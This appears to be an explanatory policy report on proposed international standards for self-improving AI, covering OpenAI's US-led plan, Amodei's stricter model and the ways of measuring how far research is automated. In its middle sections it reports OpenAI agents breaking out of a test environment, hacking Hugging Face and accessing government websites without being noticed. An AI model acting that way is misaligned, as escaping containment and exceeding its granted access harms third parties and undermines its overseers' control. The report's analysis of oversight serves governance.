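# An international safety standard for self-improving AI: the proposals, and the obstacles to a process led by the United States

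## What is self-improving AI, and why would countries want a common standard for it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The idea goes back to the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design an even smarter machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This remained a thought experiment for decades. By 2026, companies developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, were using them for much of their own research, and companies, governments and campaigners had begun to propose international rules. The best-known proposal is OpenAI's plan of September 2026, under which the United States would lead other countries in writing shared technical standards.

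### The loop and its degrees

An AI company improves its models by repeating four steps. Someone proposes a change, such as a new mix of training data, and someone writes the code for it. The company then tests the change, often on a small model first because large training runs are expensive. If the gain holds up, the company builds the change into its next full-size model. People used to do all of this work. The loop becomes recursive when AI systems take over some of it and the resulting model is better at doing it next time.

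*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes self-improving AI as a loop involving AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. No single program has to rewrite its own code. A company whose AI writes most of its code does not meet this description on that basis alone, because the next model could still be no better at research.

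It matters a great deal how much of the loop AI runs. At the low end, a researcher uses AI as a tool, asking it for a piece of code or an explanation of a bug, and makes all the important decisions. Further along, AI leads research under supervision. A person makes a broad request, the AI does most of the task, and the person corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from April 2026, in which people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, and the company's AI agents designed every experiment. At the far end, the loop is fully autonomous. AI systems develop one generation after another without human direction, though people may still supply the chips and electricity.

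*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, turns these degrees into a scale. It splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task alone). AI "assists" at 2, "collaborates" at 3 and "leads" at 4.

By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research but ran none of the measured work with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also quotes the one-quarter figure. The outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

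Whether that already counts as RSI depends on who is using the term, and sometimes on when. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, using the term for any AI development that AI speeds up. Three months later, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said that AI agents doing several days of research work was "not recursive self-improvement", and that the fully autonomous kind was not happening. Anthropic has also used the term inconsistently. Its essay reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor, and says "We are not there yet", while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry". Unless a rule against "RSI" defined the term, it could be read as forbidding something every frontier laboratory does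 or something none of them does.

### A standard, a licence, a law and a treaty

The proposals for international rules draw on four different instruments, and road traffic has an everyday example of each.

A technical standard is an agreed way to measure, test or report something. The fittings that let one child seat clip into many makes of car follow a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The organization could not require carmakers to install them, but regulations that adopted the standard did. A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting, and an authority can refuse or revoke it, as with a driving licence. A national law, such as a speed limit, binds everyone in the country whether or not they agreed to it. A treaty binds the states that join it and usually reaches individuals through those states' own laws. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention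 on Road Traffic, member countries honour each other's driving licences.

In AI, a standard might specify how a company calculates the share of its research that AI leads. A licensing system would require the company to get an authority's permission before building or releasing a model. A law could require the company to test its models by the standard, and a treaty could commit several countries to pass such laws. Governments can combine these instruments. OpenAI's June blueprint, for example, proposes a law that includes standards but no licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, would carry out mandatory evaluations, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

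A standard is appealing partly because it can be set up faster than a treaty. Standards bodies already have committees on AI, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists several in which the company takes part. Arms treaties with inspections, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow, show that rivals can check on each other, but Anthropic points out that such regimes took decades to build. However, a company or country that dislikes a standard can ignore it until a law or contract makes it binding.

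### The case for acting together

The argument for an international standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems that build their successors could improve faster than people can understand and check them.
2. If such a system failed, or someone misused it, the harm would cross borders.
3. A country that slows its own developers to prevent this may fall behind one that does not.
4. So countries have reason to apply the same checks at the same points, and for that they need a shared way to measure where those points are.

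Each premise has serious critics.

### Would the loop outrun human oversight?

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with company researchers, officials and academics. It describes two ways automation weakens oversight. People see and understand less of the research as AI does more of it, and they have less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond as research speeds up. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that stops to read everything falls behind one that doesn't. Even in the supervised case on Epoch AI's scale, where a person must approve what a leading AI produces, the definition doesn't require that person to understand it, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes.

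The usual objection is that the loop will never keep accelerating on its own, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this mathematically with a "reproduction number" for AI progress. Improvements amplify from cycle to cycle only if this number is above 1, meaning that each gain in research ability more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. The turning point therefore depends on how fast research ability grows relative to that difficulty, rather than on any particular level of intelligence. Existing tests measure parts of the loop, but not the key quantity, which is how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of the research that follows.

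Another version of the objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a system that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged. Research as a whole then runs about five times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times as fast. Toner and colleagues add that progress may keep requiring new kinds of human contribution, so that people stay central however much AI takes over. They also found that evidence does little to settle the dispute, because each side can explain away the other's data. When optimists point to a growing share of automated tasks, for example, sceptics can reply that only the easy tasks are going first.

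The fullest record of researchers' views is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the other risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI develops from a coding assistant into an autonomous researcher.

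They disagreed about what happens at the end of that path. Only two clearly dismissed RSI, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven interviewees named the supply of computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain this difference, company staff said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, while sceptics said companies that depend on investors' money have reason to exaggerate.

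The study is good evidence of what the disagreements are but weak evidence of how common each view is, because its sample was not random. The interviewers found participants by searching for papers on RSI and through personal recommendations, which probably raised the share who take the subject seriously. The study is also more than a year old. At the time, some participants described AI systems that could do one or two hours of software work. By September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could handle research tasks of several days under human direction, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

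These doubts weaken the premise less than one might expect, because oversight can fail without an intelligence explosion. If a laboratory runs five times as fast as before while its staff read a shrinking share of what it produces, it has a problem even if progress later levels off. Amdahl's law gives some reassurance, because if human review is the slow step, humans are still reviewing. Anthropic reports that people's review of code is now a bottleneck. But companies want to remove bottlenecks, and one of the professors whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means".

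### Would the harm cross borders?

Lehane argues that failures of the most capable systems could have consequences far beyond the country that developed them, and that models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, will keep approaching the frontier. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. Such an attack could also hit a target in another country. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin counts the incident among the main causes of that autumn's alarm.

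It is uncertain how much harm a self-improving system could do outside computing. An AI that excels at AI research might still be poor at biology, manufacturing or persuasion. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought that an AI would need costly new data for each field, and that many fields require slow trial and error in the physical world. If so, an automated AI laboratory would take time to have large effects beyond the laboratory, and governments could use that time to respond. Other participants thought it obvious that the skills would carry over, and Anthropic expects them to carry over to the rest of science too. Cyberattacks are a problem for the sceptics' argument, because they require much the same skills as AI research and no laboratory work.

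Another objection is that an international standard may be unnecessary, even if the harm is real. All five companies that Field and colleagues counted as frontier developers are American. If the danger starts in a handful of American laboratories, a strict American law would protect other countries too. The obstacle to that solution is competition.

### Would a country that slows alone fall behind?

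Martin compares the American laboratories to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would prefer that both hold back but does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. The same reasoning applies to states. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would do little except change who leads, and that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The company expects it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

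Lehane disputes part of this, arguing that strong safeguards help a country lead because people and governments will not adopt technology they distrust. He speaks for a company that sells the technology, but his argument is somewhat convincing for testing, monitoring and incident reporting, which take developers fairly little time, and much less convincing for a halt. A country could adopt most of a measuring standard alone and lose almost nothing, but it needs other countries to adopt the standard too when a measurement would require its developers to stop.

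China may not be racing, or may be racing towards a different goal. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. If Chinese developers have little interest in RSI, an American slowdown is less risky than Washington fears. But Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative, and a government that planned around one professor's impression from 2025 would be taking a big risk. Chinese companies could also benefit from an American pause without believing in an intelligence explosion.

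### Measuring before forbidding

Countries that accept all three premises must still decide what to agree on. The researchers in the interview study disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, tends to become a poor measure of the danger it stands for, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One interviewee at a frontier company expected that getting people to prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare". Another participant warned that a limit set too early blocks useful work and one set too late is useless.

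Almost all of them favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often before the interviewer had asked. Their suggestions included mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research, and more outside visibility into the models that companies use internally. Outside visibility matters because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. The reports would need common definitions, because companies may
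 label similar projects differently, as "AI-led" or "AI-assisted", and governments would then be comparing numbers that measure different things.

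## What did OpenAI propose, and how would a process led by the United States work?

OpenAI's plan of September 2026 is meant to supply such definitions through a process led by the United States. The company had been working towards it for months. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a summit in India that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. In May OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The versions that followed differ on who would take part, what they would get in return, and whether anyone could make a developer slow down.

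### From an American law to an international standard

The June blueprint dealt mainly with domestic law. OpenAI asked Congress to base one national law on the rules developed by California, New York and Illinois, and to override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, by a deadline set in law. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would also examine the leading developers periodically, looking at progress towards RSI and at powerful models used only inside the company.

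The blueprint's international part is one paragraph long. It proposes that democratic nations develop compatible safety rules and that the national AI safety institutes help work out shared ways to measure RSI. In the next paragraph, OpenAI called for tighter export controls to protect America's lead in compute. The blueprint gave no role to China, a member of the body that OpenAI backed in May.

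In a June blog post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, The Decoder reported. On 17 June, Altman and other AI executives had lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit, where they discussed his idea of a forum to set global standards, potentially under American leadership, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

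Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. Government representatives and independent technical experts would set standards and analyse risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs". The forum would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

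Most countries have no frontier laboratory, and their governments would have joined and accepted the standards partly to get access to the best models. The nuclear order rests on a similar bargain, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power.

The September plan does not include that offer. It has two parts, a mechanism for writing standards and a set of common measurements and reporting protocols. The plan is weaker without an inducement, but the offer also had problems. If a country must follow rules to get technology it badly needs, the rules are not really voluntary. Access would also have depended on the US government, and other governments had recent reason to doubt that an American promise of access would hold, because in June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Finally,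 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to approach the frontier. If they do, exclusion will matter less.

In his "policy window" post of 9 September, Lehane added that OpenAI would start writing standards with other laboratories immediately, "with or without government support", and that it wanted governments to agree on "when and how development should slow or stop". The post also endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had earlier declined to support. Lehane said the company had changed its position because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

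Twelve days later, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the plan that most people mean when they talk about OpenAI's proposal. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported that it came out as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly and Washington was sounding out Beijing about an AI hotline. The plan is more specific than the earlier versions about who would write the standards and what they would measure, but it is also more modest. The topics that Constantin (2026) lists in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* include a trigger for human review in place of the earlier idea of an agreed stopping point.

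Altman presented the proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue were also due to speak, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Altman told the Council that common standards should let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and he asked for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This principle is much stricter than anything in the plan, because it sets a condition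 on training, and a standard that governments are free to ignore cannot impose such a condition.

### How the September plan would work

CAISI would be at the center of the process, working with national industry bodies and the AI safety institutes of ten countries. Constantin lists these as Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. China is not among them. The standard-setters would consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. The institutes and industry bodies would presumably settle the text, since the other groups would only be consulted.

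The standards would apply only to frontier models, which would be identified by capability benchmarks regardless of how much compute the developer used. A small laboratory that trained a very capable model with little compute would therefore be covered.

OpenAI then lists three areas that the standards could cover. One is measurement, where countries would agree on how to track progress relevant to RSI and how to calculate how much research AI does autonomously inside a company. OpenAI said in the June blueprint that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI, and it wanted CAISI to treat the problem as urgent.

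The standards would also cover human oversight by identifying which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. OpenAI leaves that choice to the standard-setters. They might, for instance, let AI agents run small experiments overnight unsupervised, but require a person to step in when the agents propose a change to the software that monitors them.

The remaining area is incidents, which developers in different countries would classify, track and report on a common scale of severity. *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI official, the company wants the standards to cover incidents during testing before a model's release as well as incidents in the real world. This goes further than the June blueprint, which would have made companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models". In the best-known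 AI incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Under a rule for deployed models only, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the break-in.

A reporting rule or a severity scale helps only if the developer detects the incident. In late September OpenAI confirmed that in the middle of the year its agents had accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI. The company did not notice at first, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Monitoring therefore has to come before reporting, and Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent place for industry standards to start.

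Once the standards exist, each government decides how to use them. Suppose the institutes agree on five levels of severity and put a break-in at another company's systems at level four. Japan could pass a law that makes developers report anything at level three or above within a day. Canada could publish the scale as guidance and ask for voluntary reports. Both countries would rate the break-in at level four, but only Japan would legally require developers to report it. A government could also refuse to buy AI systems that have not gone through the agreed tests. The June blueprint recommends a similar rule for US federal agencies, which would stop using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation.

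In its September statement, which Constantin quotes, OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". This is compatible with the June blueprint, in which OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI's evaluation before release mandatory, because the blueprint concerns an American law and the statement concerns an international standard. If each government decides whether and how to adopt the standards, however, any of them could still require developers to get a licence based on the shared tests.

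The standards would also give governments a common basis for judging "safeguard sufficiency", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (Yildirim, 2026). This may be the most consequential phrase in the plan. Measuring what a model can do is mostly a technical job, but deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient requires a view on how much risk people should accept, and governments will differ on that. Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any model that a careful forecaster was uncertain about, so the standard-setters would still need to choose an acceptable level of risk or find a way to avoid choosing one.

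### Why the United States?

OpenAI's June blueprint gives most of its reasons for American leadership. The federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts on cyber, biological and nuclear threats, and it can coordinate with other countries. Part of the process already exists, since frontier developers have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI also argues that democracies are well suited to governing AI because they combine innovation with public accountability and can correct course through representative government.

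These reasons do little to show that the job should go to the American government in particular. The blueprint says that "no private company can replicate" the government's resources, and in a later post on state and federal action OpenAI says that no American state can fully replicate them either. That is a good argument for giving the job to a national government, but Britain is also a democracy with intelligence services and a well-regarded institute that tests frontier models.

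A better argument is that most of the companies at the frontier are American. The standards would measure what happens inside those companies, often on unreleased models, and only the US government can readily compel them to give access. If the United States stayed out, the other ten countries could write an excellent standard for measuring automated research but would have very little research to apply it to.

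OpenAI's international plan depends on the United States acting at home first, and OpenAI controls neither step. *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that the country needs a strong national foundation before it can lead on international standards: "American leadership globally starts with getting our own house in order". Lehane likewise wrote that the United States must establish credible standards at home if it is to lead abroad.

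### Amodei's stricter alternative

According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei prefers a more prescriptive model than Altman's, with rules closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets the FAA's requirements, and airlines cannot fly the plane until the agency certifies the design. The agency can also ground a plane already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months after two crashes killed 346 people.

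OpenAI also cites aviation as a model, noting that countries share technical standards for aircraft without giving up their national authority. It leaves out that the national authorities use those standards to decide which aircraft may fly. Amodei's comparison is with those authorities, not the shared standards.

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, a developer may release its model if CAISI runs out of time to test it, while rules like the FAA's would make the developer wait. If the results are bad, CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. As thezvi notes, it is unclear what should happen under this process if the evaluations suggest that a model is too dangerous to deploy, whereas an FAA for AI would refuse permission.

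Regulators have reason to hesitate about copying the FAA, because nobody has a science of AI models comparable to what the FAA relies on. Engineers understand the physics of aircraft well, and the agency has decades of accident records to learn from. An authority that had to approve AI models today would be partly guessing. It could delay useful systems for bad reasons or approve dangerous ones because they passed the wrong tests. OpenAI's suggestion that CAISI gain expertise before taking on new duties is therefore sensible.

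But that argument only supports delaying an approval system until the tests are good enough. OpenAI's September statement rules out including approval requirements in the standards, however good the tests become. Aviation regulation would also act too late for self-improving AI unless it were adapted. A plane can do no harm before it flies, but an AI system can run a company's research, or break into another company, months before its release. An approval system for self-improving AI would therefore have to cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own company.

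### Is OpenAI building what it wants governed?

Critics often say that OpenAI is asking governments to manage a danger that the company itself is creating. OpenAI's documents support this criticism. The first goal in its September plan includes "building an automated AI researcher".

OpenAI's target for automating research has shifted. In October 2025 the company aimed to have an AI system that could do research fully autonomously by March 2028. In their June post, Altman and Pachocki were more cautious, expecting AI to do "a significant fraction of our research" by that date alongside the company's staff. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", they wrote. By September OpenAI had largely returned to the more ambitious target. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by its own measures, and that it was making "strong progress"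 towards an automated researcher by March 2028. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

OpenAI has two replies. First, it wrote in the June post that it would "need AIs to iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Second, it distinguishes an automated researcher from fully autonomous RSI. Lehane says that OpenAI's automated researchers would work under human supervision, and that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely".

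The first reply may well be right. If models become too complicated for people to inspect, AI will probably have to do some of the inspecting. But a system that can do safety research can usually make models more capable too, and Lehane writes that OpenAI's automated researchers are meant to advance "both deep learning and alignment". So the need for AI in safety research justifies building such a system only if safety work keeps up with capabilities work. Outsiders cannot currently check whether it does. A standard that measured how much automated research goes into safety and how much into capabilities would help, and OpenAI could start publishing those figures without waiting for other countries.

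The second reply defines the danger in a way that suits OpenAI. If only AI that improves itself without any human direction is dangerous, then a system that does nearly all of the research while a few people supervise would be permitted. A company could therefore automate most of its research without reaching the point at which it has promised to stop. Lehane says that OpenAI will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, "as we have done before", and Altman told the Security Council much the same. But Lehane doesn't identify an earlier occasion in his post, which makes the assurance hard to assess.

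OpenAI's conflict of interest does not make the proposal a bad one. Developers know more than anyone else about how automated research works, so it would be strange to want them to keep quiet about the risks. The plan would also apply to OpenAI's own work, because its automated researcher is the sort of system whose activity a standard would measure and whose riskier steps would trigger human review. But the conflict does justify keeping the company out of certain decisions, above all where to set the thresholds. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses that laboratories' decisions need to serve the public interest, and a company's sincerity does not guarantee that they will.

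### Would voluntary standards favour the largest companies?

Critics also worry that voluntary standards protect established companies. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and they have staff to send to standards meetings, so the standards tend to resemble what those companies already do. A voluntary standard can also give politicians an excuse not to pass a law.

OpenAI has a fairly good answer to concerns about cost. Lehane wants safety requirements to fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems, and to exempt startups and researchers working far from the frontier. The September standards would also cover only frontier models, so a small company that builds an app on someone else's model would have no duties under them. The company most at risk is a challenger about to reach the frontier, because it would take on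 all the duties at once with fewer staff than OpenAI.

OpenAI's answer on influence is less convincing. The company says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and Altman told the Security Council that they should not lock in incumbents, but OpenAI has a head start in the drafting. It is developing its own framework for reporting misalignment incidents, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that violate human intent, and Lehane hopes this framework will inform federal policy. According to its June post on shared standards, OpenAI also takes part in Appia, an effort to make developers' safety practices compatible across organizations and countries. If the international standard ends up resembling OpenAI's internal procedures, OpenAI will already comply, while its competitors will have to rebuild their own procedures.

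The standard could hurt open-weight developers most, even if nobody intends it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misbehaviour and report it, but one that lets anyone download its model mostly cannot see how it behaves afterwards. A standard that expected continuous monitoring after release would be easy for OpenAI to meet and close to impossible for an open-weight rival. Rules about research inside the laboratory do not have this problem, since both kinds of developer can observe their own experiments. A good test of the promise of neutrality would be whether the standard-setters write separate reporting rules for the two.

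OpenAI's stated position is that voluntary standards should not replace law. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory rules and writes that industry standards would "complement—not replace" them. He also argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today. The company's priorities in June were more mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its commentary on the blueprint, found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws far more fully than the methods of measurement. It added that liability for severe harms, which would attach consequences to the other duties, appeared only as a single principle. This imbalance could suggest that OpenAI had worked out the part it wanted most, although the company has since endorsed state bills that it could have ignored.

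On 29 September the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, each company's board would be in charge of its audits, and no government body would receive reports or punish a company that broke the commitment. Even if OpenAI sincerely wants mandatory rules, it could end up with only the voluntary half of its programme.

### What the plan leaves out

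The September plan has no timetable. The International Organization for Standardization typically takes about three years to develop a new standard. At that pace, a standard begun in September 2026 would be ready in autumn 2029, about a year and a half after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. CAISI and its partners could work faster, especially on something simple like a severity scale, but the plan doesn't require them to.

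The process also has no means of enforcement. A country could join and adopt none of the standards, and a company could report false figures to a government that had no way to check them. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question about Altman's forum too, because developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. It also reports that analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Altman acknowledged the need for enforcement when he called for countries to "verify compliance", but he did not explain what inspectors would look at or who would send them.

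The plan also gives little detail on how the institutes would reach decisions. If Britain's institute wanted human review at a lower level of automation than CAISI did, CAISI might prevail because the United States would lead the process. The plan relies heavily on CAISI, which OpenAI said in June still needed a permanent legal basis, more money and a faster way to hire experts.

OpenAI has since promised to provide some of the missing detail. In a later paper mainly about cybersecurity, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it said it would soon publish concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier", which would combine joint action by the laboratories with government measures that change their incentives.

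## What would the standard have to measure?

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI progress and suggested tying them to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Until then, companies had mostly reported how much of their own work AI does, such as the code it writes or the research it leads. These figures differ widely even within one company, so when a rule takes effect depends largely on which measure it uses.

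### Code written by AI

A company can easily calculate this share by counting the code that its engineers merge into the shared codebase and working out what fraction a model wrote. At Anthropic the share was in the low single figures in early 2025 (Ginns, Preston and Murray, *How to govern self-improving AI*, 2026), above 80 per cent in May 2026 (State of AI, *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, 2026) and above 90 per cent in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). State of AI was correcting a viral post that had misstated the May figure as 80 per cent of the company's engineers having "moved to agents".

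A bigger problem is that the amount of code written is a poor proxy for research progress. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, Infobae reported, while METR estimates that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Amdahl's law helps explain the gap, as a discussion started by METR's Thomas Kwa suggests. If an engineer spends half the day deciding what to build and reading the results, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. With output up 45-fold, engineers must be giving most of the new code far less thought per line, or writing it for projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

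Google DeepMind's figures also suggest that having AI write more code doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, but DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Without an agreed measure, outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind's research sped up in those weeks or the company just described it differently.

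The share of code written by AI is also close to its maximum, so a company at 90 per cent can hand over much more of its research to AI without the figure rising much.

### Research led by AI

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct measure, the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. To make the estimate, it had its own models rate how much of each piece of work AI had done. It also published measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute.

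Under that method, Claude is grading Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it overrates or underrates itself, though Anthropic could show this by having people rate a random sample of the same work and publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's. The weighting of tasks matters just as much. In a laboratory with ten tasks, AI might lead six that take an hour each, while people lead four that take a working week each. AI would then lead 60 per cent of the tasks but less than 4 per cent of the hours. Both figures are correct, so a standard has to specify which one to use.

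Counting tasks also leaves out research judgement, which many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to learn last. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It would be useful for the standard to include a common test of this kind, because a company gives up more control when its AI chooses the next experiment than when the AI only runs it.

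### Agent work per researcher

OpenAI reports its agents' work in agent-workdays, which it calculates by adding up the running time of all its agents and dividing by eight hours, according to The Rundown AI. It counts people in research support roles as researchers. Fortune reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By OpenAI's later figures, agent-workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

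*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) says the 3.1 figure measures how long agents work and does not mean that research is three times faster. An agent that spends eight hours failing adds as much to the total as one that spends them making a discovery. The figure can even fall as models improve, since a model that finished every job in half the time would halve it. It is also an average, and use varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

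OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) sensibly treats agent use as an input to research and reports it separately from outputs such as experiments. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Because the agents' performance is so uneven, a single average would hide the fact that people still do the hardest engineering.

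### Where would a threshold of one half fall?

Countries could agree that outsiders must review a developer's research once AI does half of the work, but the companies' own figures conflict on whether AI already does that much.

| Measure | Company and date | Figure | Past one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Anthropic, September 2026 | over 90% | Yes |
| Research led by AI | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | No |
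| Agents' share of all workdays | OpenAI, August 2026 | 76% (3.1 of 4.1) | Yes |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish alone | OpenAI, November 2026 | 46% | Not quite |
| Code changes without human steering or contribution | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | about 12% | No |

Anthropic would have passed the threshold by May 2026 if the rule counted code, but would have been only about halfway to it in August if the rule counted research led by AI.

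It is also hard to say how much warning the research measure would give. The share rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August, and at that pace it would reach one half in about February 2027. But the share also grew at least 26-fold in those six months, and if that exponential growth continued, it would reach one half about five weeks after the August figure. A government would need an earlier threshold, perhaps at 10 per cent, to have time to prepare for the main one.

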